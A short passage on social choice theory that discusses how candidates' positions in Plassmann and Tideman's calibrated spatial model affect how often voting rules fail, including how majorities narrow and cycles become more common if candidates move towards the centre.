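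Estimates of how often rules fail are less reliable, because they depend more on where the candidates stand. In the calibrated spatial model, the crossing point is typically 0.6 standard deviations from the centre of the electorate. If a new rule led all three candidates to move halfway towards the centre, the crossing point would also move halfway, to 0.3. The most lopsided contest possible would then narrow from 73–27 to 62–38. Random variation would reverse more majorities, and cycles would be more common than in the elections to which Plassmann and Tideman fitted their model.
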